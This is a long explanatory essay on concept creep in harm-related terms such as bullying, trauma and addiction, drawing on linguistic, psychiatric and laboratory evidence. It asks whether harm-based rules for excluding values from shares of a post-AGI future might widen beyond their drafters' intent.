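# Concept creep in categories of harm, and what it means for rules that exclude values as harmful

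## What is a harm-based exclusion rule, and why would anyone want one for the long-term future?

Concept creep, which the psychologist Nick Haslam described in 2016, is the gradual widening of the meaning of harm-related concepts such as abuse, bullying, trauma and violence. It affects any rule that uses one of these concepts to decide who loses something, including a rather speculative rule about the long-term future. Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask how people with incompatible values might share the resources of a future that advanced AI has made enormously rich, and some of them would give no share to harmful values. If the meaning of "harmful" tends to widen, such a rule could exclude people its drafters never had in mind, including people they merely disliked.

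Family law has a familiar harm-based exclusion rule. Parents decide most things about how their children live, and the state generally does not ask whether they decide well, but a parent who abuses a child can lose that authority. An exclusion rule denies a person, group or value system a standing or share that others have. This one is harm-based because its stated ground is harm, not the parent's religion or politics. How many parents it applies to depends on what counts as abuse, which the text of the law only partly defines.

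In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. (Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.) Under ordinary liberal principles, nobody has grounds to stop them from using their own backyards this way, any more than to stop stamp collectors or Mormons. But they may not torture anyone there, and Carlsmith does not extend the same tolerance to sadists who want a private torture chamber or to people who demand to own sentient slaves. Proposals for the long-term future apply the same structure to galaxies instead of backyards.

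### Dividing up the galaxies

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the idea at length. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve, and argues that people are unlikely to agree on which futures those are. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people who start with different convictions and reflect in different ways could still reach very different conclusions.

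So the essay treats trade as more promising. Suppose most people hold ordinary moral views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its own utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted, because one galaxy is enough for the majority's goals. Groups can also share a place. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both. Trade helps less when groups want rival versions of the same thing, as when two believers agree that worship matters but disagree about which god to worship.

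Other writers propose different arrangements. *Stratified Utopia*, a LessWrong post, gives nearby resources to everyday human values and distant ones to more exotic aims, and puts the chance of something like this at about 5%. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy, and tentatively favours spreading power widely so that there is more to gain from trade. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* fears that splitting the universe into camps could lead to war and threats between them, and prefers one shared superintelligence over which the United States and China each hold some influence. That arrangement would divide votes instead of galaxies, but somebody would still have to decide who gets a vote.

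Forethought warns against leaving that to simple majority rule, because a majority could ban activities that it cares little about but a minority values highly. By the essay's own reasoning, the loss might be very large. Forethought's hopes for trade depend on a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who hold the correct moral view and bargain on its behalf. Forethought also argues that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird, even alien. A ban based on what most people dislike would therefore have a good chance of excluding the correct view.

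### Why leave anyone out?

This trading depends on each group tolerating what the others do in their own territory, and sometimes they can't. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* objects that some people's utopias are worse than nothing by one another's standards.

Threats make this worse. In Forethought's example, Bob cares deeply about cruelty to animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. On the many moral views that weigh bads more heavily than goods, most of the future's value could disappear even if only a small fraction of resources were used to carry out threats. Forethought adds that it is not obvious that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable or acceptable to all sides.

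Alice is at least bargaining, and would leave the animals alone in exchange for something else. The researcher Thomas Cederborg has drawn attention to people who sincerely want what others most dread. His example concerns a plan for what a superintelligent AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, so far as their wishes then agreed. The AI also needs a way to settle conflicts between wishes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the plan, borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which every person has a delegate. The delegates negotiate as though a lottery would settle the vote, so that a faction with 1% of the delegates would have a 1% chance of getting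 everything its own way.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, asks what happens if a few delegates represent fanatics who believe that heretics deserve to suffer as much as possible. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note on the Arbital page that year, and put numbers on it. Say that a friendly decider can use a given amount of resources to produce a gain of 1 for everyone else, and a hostile decider can use the same amount to produce a loss of 100. If 1% of possible deciders are hostile, the expected result for the rest is

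0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

The 99% expect to do slightly worse from the lottery than if nothing happened, so they would prefer a deal worth exactly 0 to them, in which the 1% take every resource but refrain from doing harm. More generally, if a fraction *p* of deciders is hostile and the harm is *L* times the gain, the expected result is (1 − *p*) − *pL*, which is negative once *L* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. That threshold is 99 when 1% are hostile. It is 999,999 when one person in a million is hostile, but harm devised by a superintelligence could exceed even that. Cederborg's fanatics want punishment, not just resources, so they would trade their small chance of inflicting the worst punishment for a near-certainty of inflicting a lesser one. The heretics' delegates would vote for that deal because they would still fear the lottery.

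The figures are an illustration. Nobody has measured how many people would want such a thing, and fanatics who knew more and thought longer might stop wanting it. Cederborg is less hopeful, and observes in a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good* that the wish to see heretics in eternal torment recurs throughout human history. Cederborg also writes on a forum profile that no one noticed the flaw for over a decade, which is a fair reason to distrust anyone's confidence in designs of this kind.

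In his note, Yudkowsky considers the example more than enough reason to drop the lottery. Cederborg points out that without the lottery, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else, so some protection against sincere malice looks necessary either way. Cederborg would filter people's wishes rather than exclude anyone. A preference about Steve would count only if it amounted to concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatic would keep a delegate and a say in everything else. Cederborg thinks almost any common-sense reading of these terms would remove the threat, which is probably right for torture. It is less clear for milder cases, since people who want to run Steve's life for Steve's own good would also claim to be showing concern.

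### Why exclude nobody?

In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky opposed building filters of this kind into the starting rules. If programmers can decide whom to exclude, everyone has a motive to fight over who the programmers are. Including every living person gives them less to fight about. Yudkowsky gave the example of al-Qaeda programmers who were building the AI and sincerely feared getting it wrong. An outsider could not persuade them to extrapolate the wishes of only secular liberals, and they could not persuade the outsider to extrapolate the wishes of only Muslims, but each could advise the other to include the whole world. He wrote that programmers would be "taking over the world by proxy" if they instead had the AI search for leaders who met the programmers' own criteria of wisdom and kindness.

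Yudkowsky also expected that if he wrote his own list of ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. These mistakes would tend to stay, because extra rules are often harder to remove from such a system than to add.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the policy was risky. Perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to be kind on reflection. The other 80% might then disenfranchise them, or vote for a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but judged it more dangerous to tinker with the process in advance. The programmers could refuse to go ahead, or appoint a final judge who could stop the process, but nobody was to steer it.

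The Arbital page concedes more to the case for exclusion. It gives the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote, based on their extrapolated wishes, on the result of including everyone. If they find that result too horrible to allow, the AI runs the process again without the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare. The page defends this as the smallest filter that would solve the problem, and argues that its targets can't fairly complain because they would have acted just as unilaterally. So a plan meant to include everybody has an exclusion rule in reserve, based on indifference to others, which is close to harm but not quite the same.

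*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, argues for choosing from the outset whose wishes count, for example those of Nobel laureates, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners. Scanning a few hundred brains would be easier than scanning seven billion, and the laureates' wishes would conflict less. The author also trusts them more than humanity at large to turn out decent on reflection, and considers the unfairness of disenfranchising everyone else negligible beside the joy and suffering at stake. The author sees no inconsistency in preferring a select group while wanting al-Qaeda to include all of humanity, because the group al-Qaeda would choose would be worse than humanity as a whole, and the laureates would be better.

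Commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to give everyone anyway, and saw no reason to think great scientists are more likely to have good character. Another mentioned taking volunteers and screening out sociopaths, which would leave the decision to whoever defines a sociopath. The argument from stakes has force, because a slight to the people left out counts for little if the wrong choice means catastrophe. But it doesn't prevent the fight that worried Yudkowsky, because every other faction can make the same argument for its own list.

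### How a narrow rule could grow

Suppose the drafters settle on a modest rule that denies a share to any value system whose followers would torture others. Under Haslam's account of concept creep, this rule could expand in two ways. In horizontal creep, a concept comes to cover new kinds of phenomena, as when bullying comes to include conduct online or at work. This might extend the rule to a religious community that shuns people who leave it, on the grounds that shunning is psychological torture. In vertical creep, a concept comes to cover milder cases of the same kind, as when a single unkind act counts as bullying. This might extend the rule to a community that smacks its children.

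Either change could happen by amendment or by interpretation. To widen the rule, for example, someone could amend the text to cover more, or the people who apply it could read the same text more broadly. An amendment is at least visible, because somebody has to propose the new words, but interpretation can widen the rule one case at a time without anyone deciding to widen it.

Every drafter has to leave some room for this. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which is about giving values to AI systems, observes that applying principles written in natural language to specific cases means weighing values that may have no common measure. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, proposes that AI systems represent many conceptions of the good, anchored to values that at the very least "do not preclude" liberty and pluralism. A government that jails dissidents fails that test, but two conscientious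 readers could disagree about whether a monastery whose members vow lifelong obedience fails it too.

Ordinary laws have the same weakness, but legislatures can repeal them. The long-term proposals add the risk of lock-in, a state in which a rule or set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals have to be made early because they depend on shared uncertainty about the future, despite the common view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they have learned and reflected much more. An exclusion clause in an early deal would rest on the judgement of people who had not yet done much of that reflection. Lock-in might also fix the clause's wording but not how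 later readers interpret it, and a broad interpretation, once established, could be as hard to undo as the clause itself.

Carlsmith argues that the more differences in values a society accepts as grounds for coercion, the more it is asking either for coercion or for everyone to have the same values. Whether a short list of intolerable differences would stay short is partly an empirical matter, and it divides into three questions. First, is a rule that its drafters meant to be narrow likely to widen, by either route? Second, if it does widen, does it reach views that people merely dislike, whose followers would harm nobody by the drafters' standard? A rule could grow a good deal and still exclude only cruelty that earlier readers had overlooked. Third, can drafters prevent the unwanted kind of growth through the wording, rules of interpretation, or the choice of who or what applies the criteria?

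## Have concepts of harm really widened?

Psychologists have clearly widened some of their own definitions. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) followed six concepts (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) through decades of research and argued that all of them had expanded to cover new kinds of cases, milder cases or, more often, both. It is much less clear how far this has happened outside psychology, or whether concepts of harm widen more than others do.

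### Older and newer definitions

Bullying is the easiest case to follow. The extracts from the paper that Haidt (2016) reprints in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* begin with the psychologist Dan Olweus, who pioneered research on bullying in the 1970s. He defined it as deliberate, repeated mistreatment of a child by one or more people with more power, whether in size, numbers or status. Researchers later applied the word to adults at work and to messages sent online. They also relaxed Olweus's conditions one at a time, so that a single incident or an attack on an equal could count. A 2003 review of workplace bullying reported that definitions typically left out intent and stressed the victim's perception. Ten years later Olweus himself wrote that the targeted student should have the final say on whether there was an imbalance of power.

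The extracts cite a warning that US state anti-bullying statutes now contain the wider definition of bullying, and that schools might have to report and investigate everything from playground teasing to aggravated assault.

Ordinary usage may have been wide all along, though. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that, in a study, the researcher Tracy Vaillancourt asked children and young people what bullying was. Almost all (92%) mentioned aggressive behaviour, even if it happened only once, but only 26% mentioned a power imbalance, 6% repetition and 1.7% intent. The study came long after Olweus's definition, so it doesn't show what children meant in the 1970s. Still, some of the apparent creep may come from researchers giving up a technical definition that the public never shared. A drafter who put Olweus's definition into a rule and left ordinary readers to apply it would face the same gap between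 technical and ordinary meanings from the start.

The meaning of "trauma" changed in larger steps. Psychiatrists in the mid-twentieth century used the word for a physical agent that damaged the brain. In 1980 the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, recognised post-traumatic stress disorder, and a distressing experience could then count as trauma without physical injury. The experience still had to be "outside the range of usual human experience" and distressing to almost everyone. Rape, combat and torture generally qualified, while bereavement, chronic illness and marital conflict generally did not. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) note in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* that more recent definitions include stressful events that a person experiences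 only indirectly, and some that are fairly common. A US government mental health agency now defines trauma as the result of any event or circumstances that a person experiences as harmful or threatening and that have lasting adverse effects on their functioning and well-being.

The agency's definition of trauma still requires lasting damage, so Haidt goes too far when he comments that anyone can now claim to have been traumatised by anything. The definition covers a wider range of events than the 1980 standard, but is stricter about their effects. A soldier who came home from combat with no lasting ill effects had been through a traumatic event by the 1980 standard, but has no trauma by the agency's. Haslam was more ambivalent about the trend than Haidt and, according to McBain (2022) in *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war*, did not expect the paper to cause such a stir.

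The concepts of abuse, addiction, and prejudice have widened in similar ways. Early research on abuse covered physical and sexual abuse, but psychologists later added emotional abuse, abuse between adult partners, and neglect, so a parent can now abuse a child by failing to do something. Addiction once meant physical dependence on a substance. It came to include gambling and internet use, and some writers now speak of "soft" addictions, which are closer to bad habits. Prejudice first meant hostility towards an outgroup, then grew to cover unease, unconscious associations, and ambiguous slights that the target perceives but the speaker denies. Haslam considered each extension of prejudice arguably well justified, so widening a concept does not necessarily make it worse.

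Several of these changes give more weight to how the affected person sees things. A rule that excludes value systems that harm others would exclude many more of them if the people who felt harmed decided what counted as harm.

Case studies can show that widening has happened, but not how common it is. Haslam chose six concepts that seemed to fit the pattern, and a few influential definitions may not represent how most people use a word. Researchers have therefore begun to study very large collections of text.

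### Measuring breadth in text

The method relies on an old idea in linguistics, that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it. A program processes a large body of text and gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. To study how the word "bullying" was used in the 1990s, researchers sample sentences from that decade that contain it. They represent each use by the average of the vectors of the surrounding words. Then they compare every pair of uses by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the average similarity falls from one decade to the next, the word is appearing in more varied contexts, and researchers treat its meaning as broader.

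Suppose, for example, that each vector has only two numbers, the first for school and the second for work. Three sentences from the 1990s have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). All have length 1, so the similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers:

- first and second: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
- first and third: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8
- second and third: also 0.8

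The average similarity between the earlier sentences is 0.87. Three sentences from the 2000s have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Their pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.47. If breadth is 1 minus the average similarity, it has risen from 0.13 to 0.53 because one writer is now discussing bullying in an office.

Vylomova and colleagues applied a method of this kind to 871,340 abstracts from 875 psychology journals. They sampled 50 uses of each word per decade from the 1980s to the 2010s and repeated the sampling ten times. Addiction, bullying and harassment had broadened since the 1990s. Prejudice had narrowed somewhat, and trauma had hardly changed, although its use had risen the most steeply of any word in the study.

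Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, repeated the exercise with a newer language model and compared the abstracts with general American text, including fiction, newspapers, magazines and television, from 1970 to 2017. The two sets of text often disagreed:

| Concept | Psychology abstracts | General American text |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Broadened steadily from the 1970s | Broadened slightly |
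| Bullying | Broadened into the 2000s, then narrowed | Little change |
| Harassment | Broadened sharply into the 1990s, then levelled off | Broadened in the 2000s |
| Prejudice | Narrowed in the 2010s | Continued to broaden |
| Trauma | Broadened slightly, from an already broad start | Some broadening, but few early uses |

According to the chapter's summary, the results confirm the hypothesis. The chapter's conclusion is more cautious, and describes the changes as neither consistent nor linear and as clearer in psychology than elsewhere. Some of the early figures rest on little data because the word "harassment" was rare in the 1980s.

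The evidence on addiction is stronger, because the researchers also looked at which words had vectors most similar to that of "addiction". In psychology abstracts from the 1980s, these included "heroin", "narcotic" and "methadone". By the 2010s they also included "internet", "gaming" and "cybersex", as the newer definitions would suggest. In general text, the closest words were still mostly about drugs and alcohol. If psychologists' wider concept is spreading to the public, it had not spread far by 2017.

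### Do varied contexts mean a wider definition?

A topic that gets more attention will turn up in more kinds of story even if everyone still means the same thing by it, so concepts of harm need not have widened.

In *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, Baes and Haslam (2026) tested this with the word "schizophrenia" in 109,940 sentences from US news published between 1985 and 2025. Its contexts became significantly more varied, even when they capped the sample at 500 sentences a year so that heavier coverage could not inflate the result. They then sorted the uses by dictionary sense. On average, about 95% of the uses they could classify referred to the psychiatric condition, about 1% to the mistaken idea of a split personality, and about 4% were metaphors, as when a writer accuses a government of schizophrenia. These shares barely changed in forty years. Journalists were writing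 about the same illness in a wider range of stories, including legal and policy reports.

The sorting was imperfect, since about 16% of uses fitted none of the categories and the sentence that scored highest as a metaphor was about the split-personality misconception. Still, the study shows that the usual measure can rise when a definition has not changed, which weakens every earlier result that depends on the measure alone. It doesn't show that the definitions of bullying or addiction stayed the same, because psychiatrists have kept the diagnosis of schizophrenia fairly stable for a century and there was little reason to expect its core meaning to widen much. *Survey in Characterizing Semantic Change* (2024) uses a stricter test, under which a word broadens only if it gains meanings. By that test, schizophrenia did not broaden.

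An exclusion rule does not cover more people just because its terms are used more often or in more contexts. If commentators began to mention torture in debates about farming, prisons and video games, the word would appear in more varied contexts, but a rule against torturers would exclude the same people until someone decided that farmers were torturers too.

Words unrelated to harm also broaden. *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (2020) found new types of use for many words, including "disk" and "address". *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) used the neutral word "perception" as a control in a study of "mental health" and "mental illness" from 1970 to the mid-2010s. In psychology abstracts, all three terms appeared in more varied contexts over time.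 In general American text, "perception" also broadened, while "mental health" narrowed.

It remains uncertain whether concepts of harm widen faster than others. Vylomova and colleagues called for systematic study of this in 2019, and a comparison with one control word is weak evidence. If concepts in general tend to widen, drafters could not avoid the problem by choosing a criterion other than harm.

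### Milder cases

Studies that measure how varied a word's contexts are mostly detect horizontal creep. To look for vertical creep, researchers have used people's emotional ratings of words. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, collected every word within five words of "anxiety" or "depression" in psychology abstracts and general American text from 1970 to 2018. They gave each word a severity score from 2 to 18 by adding people's ratings of how unpleasant and how agitating it was. If the two concepts had stretched to cover everyday worry and sadness, the average score should have fallen.

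It rose for both words in both collections. In the abstracts, this was largely because writers increasingly mentioned each condition beside the other, or beside "disorder" and "symptom", which score 10.1 and 9.8, well above the average of about 7.9. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found the opposite for trauma, which came to appear among milder words in psychology abstracts. Baes and colleagues summarize similar work on anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma, and call the findings mixed.

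The severity score can rise even as the cases being described become milder. Critics of psychiatry complain that doctors treat ordinary sadness as a disorder. If they are right, people will write about mild sadness using words like "disorder" and "symptom", which raise the score. Xiao and colleagues read the result as evidence that writers increasingly treat the two conditions as illnesses. Their study counts against vertical creep as they defined it, but it can't show how severe the cases were.

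Baes and colleagues tried a more direct indicator, how often writers add adjectives such as "severe" or "serious" to "mental illness". If the term comes to include mild conditions, people who mean the worst cases may need those adjectives. In psychology abstracts, use of the adjectives rose and later fell, which might be a response to vertical creep, but general American text showed no trend.

### Looser diagnoses?

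Psychiatry offers a better test because its manuals state who qualifies for a diagnosis. Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, gathered 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same group of people under two consecutive editions, from DSM-III in 1980 to DSM-5 in 2013. If 10 people in a group meet the older criteria for a disorder and 12 meet the newer ones, the ratio of newer to older diagnoses is 1.2. Because the people are the same, neither a real increase in illness nor greater public awareness can affect the ratio.

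*Kaleidoscope* (2020), a column in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, reports that 476 such ratios averaged 1.0, meaning the criteria had become neither looser nor stricter overall. Haslam and Fabiano called the results surprising in The Conversation, since it had seemed obvious to them that the manual had steadily inflated diagnoses. Disorders did differ, and *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021), which reviews this research, names attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism, and some eating and substance use disorders as diagnoses that expanded.

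An earlier study, *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness*, examined the wording of the criteria for 81 disorders and came to a different conclusion. It classified each change by whether it would, in theory, let more or fewer people qualify, and found that expansion was common. The two findings are compatible, because a looser phrase makes no practical difference if everyone who meets it would have qualified anyway. Fabiano and Haslam's evidence on actual diagnoses is the better guide to how many people a revision adds to those diagnosed.

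Their method can't detect horizontal creep, however, because a disorder new to the manual has no older criteria for comparison. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* reports that the number of diagnoses more than tripled, from 106 in the first edition to 365 in the revised fourth. Much of that increase may be finer sorting. The psychiatrists Zimmerman and Spitzer argued that almost all the new labels divide existing forms of illness into more specific types. But some people did come under the manual for the first time. In the extracts Haidt reprints, Haslam lists insomniacs, bulimics and shy adults among those who would have had a diagnosis under the third edition but not under the first.

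The manual is also the closest thing in this research to a written rule, and each revision was in effect an amendment. On average, three decades of revisions did not make existing diagnoses easier to get, despite constant accusations that they had. This is evidence against the idea that any written category of harm must loosen over time. But categories can also widen through interpretation. If family doctors gradually began to read the same criteria more generously, a study in which researchers apply both editions to the same patients would not detect it.

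### Why might concepts of harm widen?

Haslam attributes concept creep mainly to a growing sensitivity to harm, which he connects with a liberal moral agenda. The main evidence comes from *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019), which measured how often 304 moral words appeared each year in English-language books in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. The use of words about suffering and care declined gradually until about 1960, apart from rises around the two world wars, and then rose steeply from about 1980. This timing fits reasonably well with that of concept creep, since Vylomova and colleagues found that the five concepts they studied changed most between the 1980s and the 1990s.

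But the study measured how often people used these words, not how widely they applied them. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes harm as the only one of five moral domains to rise steeply from around 1980, but Wheeler and colleagues report that words about purity, and general moral words such as "good" and "evil", also rebounded sharply at about that time. People may have become more moralistic in general. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that a revival of social conservatism helped bring back general moral language.

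Success may also make a concept spread. The extracts in Haidt compare concepts to species that expand into new territory. The success of research on childhood bullying in the 1970s and 1980s may have made the idea attractive to workplace researchers in the 1990s. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which growing use of the word "trauma" helped to broaden its meaning. This explanation would apply equally well to a successful concept unrelated to harm.

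Some widening may be deliberate. Baes and colleagues mention, among the proposed causes, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument about "opprobrium entrepreneurs", people who stretch a concept on purpose so that the condemnation attached to it falls on new targets. Such people would have far more to gain from redefining "harmful" in an exclusion rule for the long-term future than in a journal abstract, because success could deprive a rival of its galaxies. The rival would also have strong reason to fight back. Evidence from everyday language, where few people lose anything directly when a word's meaning widens, is a weak guide to how that contest would end.

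Finally, harm itself may have declined. As fewer Americans endorsed openly hostile statements about minorities in the late twentieth century, psychologists began to study subtler forms of prejudice. They may have become better at noticing prejudice, or they may have begun to count milder cases because clear ones were becoming rare. It is hard to tell which from historical records, but an experimenter can make clear cases rare and see whether people start to count borderline ones.

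## Do people widen a category when clear cases become rare?

People often count more borderline cases as members of a category when clear members become rare, at least in laboratory sessions of about an hour in which nobody tells them whether their answers are right. After running seven experiments, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues named this effect "prevalence-induced concept change" (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). The effect is harmless when a shopper accepts speckled bananas as ripe because there are few yellow ones, but it would be alarming if a police officer began to treat jaywalking as assault because violent crime had fallen.

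### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, for half a second each and pressed a key to say whether each one was blue. For about half the students, 50% of the dots came from the bluer half of the range throughout. For the rest, that share fell in steps after the first 200 dots to 6%, where it stayed for the last 650. Students in the stable group judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start. The other group began to call some colours blue that they had earlier called not blue, mostly from the middle of the range.

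The other experiments varied this design:

| Study | Participants | Items judged | What the experimenters changed | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | Made blue dots rare | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | Warned students that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | Told some students to be consistent, and offered some of them a bonus for it | Widened in all groups with fewer blue dots |
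| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | Cut the share of blue dots suddenly for some students | Widened about equally |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Made blue dots more common | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | Made threatening faces rare | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | Made unethical proposals rare | Widened |

Levari and colleagues stress that the effect survived both the instruction and the payment in the third study, but their supplement shows that the two had different effects. Compared with the stable group, answers drifted by an estimated 21.98 among students with no special instructions, 27.84 among those simply told to answer the same way if they saw a dot again, and 15.34 among those who also had a chance at one of five $10 bonuses. The instruction alone did not help and may have increased the drift, while drift in the group offered the very small incentive was about 30% lower on this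 scale than with no special instructions. Someone with a serious reason to be consistent might drift even less.

The fifth study suggests that this kind of widening is reversible. When blue dots became more common, students grew stricter about what counted as blue. In a ratchet, by contrast, it is easier to add things to a category than to remove them.

The seventh study comes closest to an exclusion rule. Students played members of a board that approves or rejects research on human volunteers. Online raters had already scored the proposals, which ranged from the innocuous (listing cities one would like to visit) to the revolting (licking frozen human faeces). Others were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it cures itching. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they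 had earlier approved. The board's instructions had not changed, so the students had widened the category by interpreting it differently. The shift was in the ambiguous proposals, and the experiment gives no reason to think that students would have gone on to reject innocuous ones.

### How a dot can become bluer without changing

The leading explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci set out in 1965. It assumes that people judge an item partly by its place in the range, meaning how far it lies between the lowest and highest items they have met. They also judge it by its rank, meaning the proportion of recent items that fall below it. The judgement is a weighted average of the two:

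judgement = *w* × place in range + (1 − *w*) × rank

A dot halfway between the most purple and the most blue has a place in the range of 0.50. While the two colours are equally common, half of the recent dots are less blue than this one, so its rank is also 0.50. If both parts weigh equally, the judgement is 0.50. If 94% of recent dots fall below it, the judgement becomes

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.25 + 0.47 = 0.72.

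The same dot now seems almost three-quarters of the way to pure blue. Suppose a student calls any dot that scores above 0.50 blue, and the dots are spread evenly within each half of the range. A dot only 35% of the way along now scores just over 0.50, which is the average of its position (0.35) and the share of recent dots that fall below it (about 0.66). The student's boundary for blue has moved from the midpoint to about a third of the way along.

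If people make this adjustment automatically, that would help explain why warnings do so little. The theory also suggests that making the few remaining clear cases more extreme would help. Levari tested this in 2022, and Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that it reduced or eliminated the effect. In the example, if much bluer dots stretched the range until the old midpoint lay only a quarter of the way up, its score would be 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.94, or about 0.60. By the same reasoning, a panel that still reviewed an occasional case of real torture would be less likely to see torture in a religious community that shuns people who leave it.

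*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (Mühlbauer, 2025) reports two experiments that reproduced the colour effect. Range-frequency theory predicted the effect's size and timing, but so did a rival model of how people set their threshold for saying yes. The mix of colours also changed people's judgements of how similar the colours were, in a task with no sorting into categories, so the effect probably isn't just a habit of pressing one key. Many standard models of categorisation predict a shift in the opposite direction, and Albrecht and Spektor found that opposite shift in a small neural network.

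### Rare things also go unnoticed

Older research found that people who look for rare things tend to miss them. In one simulated baggage check, volunteers missed far more guns and knives when the prevalence of weapons fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large average shift towards caution in reporting, of about 1.8 standard deviations. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its size may be overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

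Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the conflict to whether people are told if their answers are right. They analysed results from 51 online participants, who each judged whether dots were blue, 600 times with feedback after every answer and 600 times without. After the first 200 dots in each set, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue than before, including some of the bluest. Without feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue.

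The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often and suspect they have become too strict, so they start saying "yes" to doubtful cases. People with feedback notice that when blue dots are rare, most of their mistakes are calling a purple dot blue, so they say "yes" less.

A second experiment, with 48 people and a range of rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who did the version with feedback first did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the stricter standard they had just learned. Wolfe found a similar carry-over in a large online study of skin-lesion images, *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022).

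Feedback does not explain all the results. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. When abnormal cells became rarer, feedback made both groups more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though it affected the professionals less. Without feedback, neither group's standard shifted significantly. Fingerprint examiners in an earlier study also kept a steady standard without feedback. In *Hip fracture or not?* (2023), novices were more willing to diagnose a fracture when fractures were rare, and experts when they were common.

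Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe reviewed such studies and conclude that widening is most reliable when people get no feedback, do not know how common the target is, and have no clear standard to apply. The warning in Levari's second study may have failed because it told students that blue dots would become rarer but not how rare. In other experiments, people who knew the actual rate became more cautious even without feedback. A clear standard doesn't always prevent widening, though. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for the letter T among Ls. When Ts became rare, the 98 people who got no feedback reported more Ts that were not there, while the 106 who got feedback missed more of the real ones.

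### How well the effect holds up

Mühlbauer and Lyu and colleagues both reproduced the basic colour effect, but a student's attempt failed. The researcher Lukas Röseler reported this in March 2026 on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that seeks partners for new replications. He said that the original data for the first study checked out, but that the student had failed to replicate the study with online participants. Röseler gives no sample size, and Lyu and colleagues did find the effect online, so this failure is still weak evidence.

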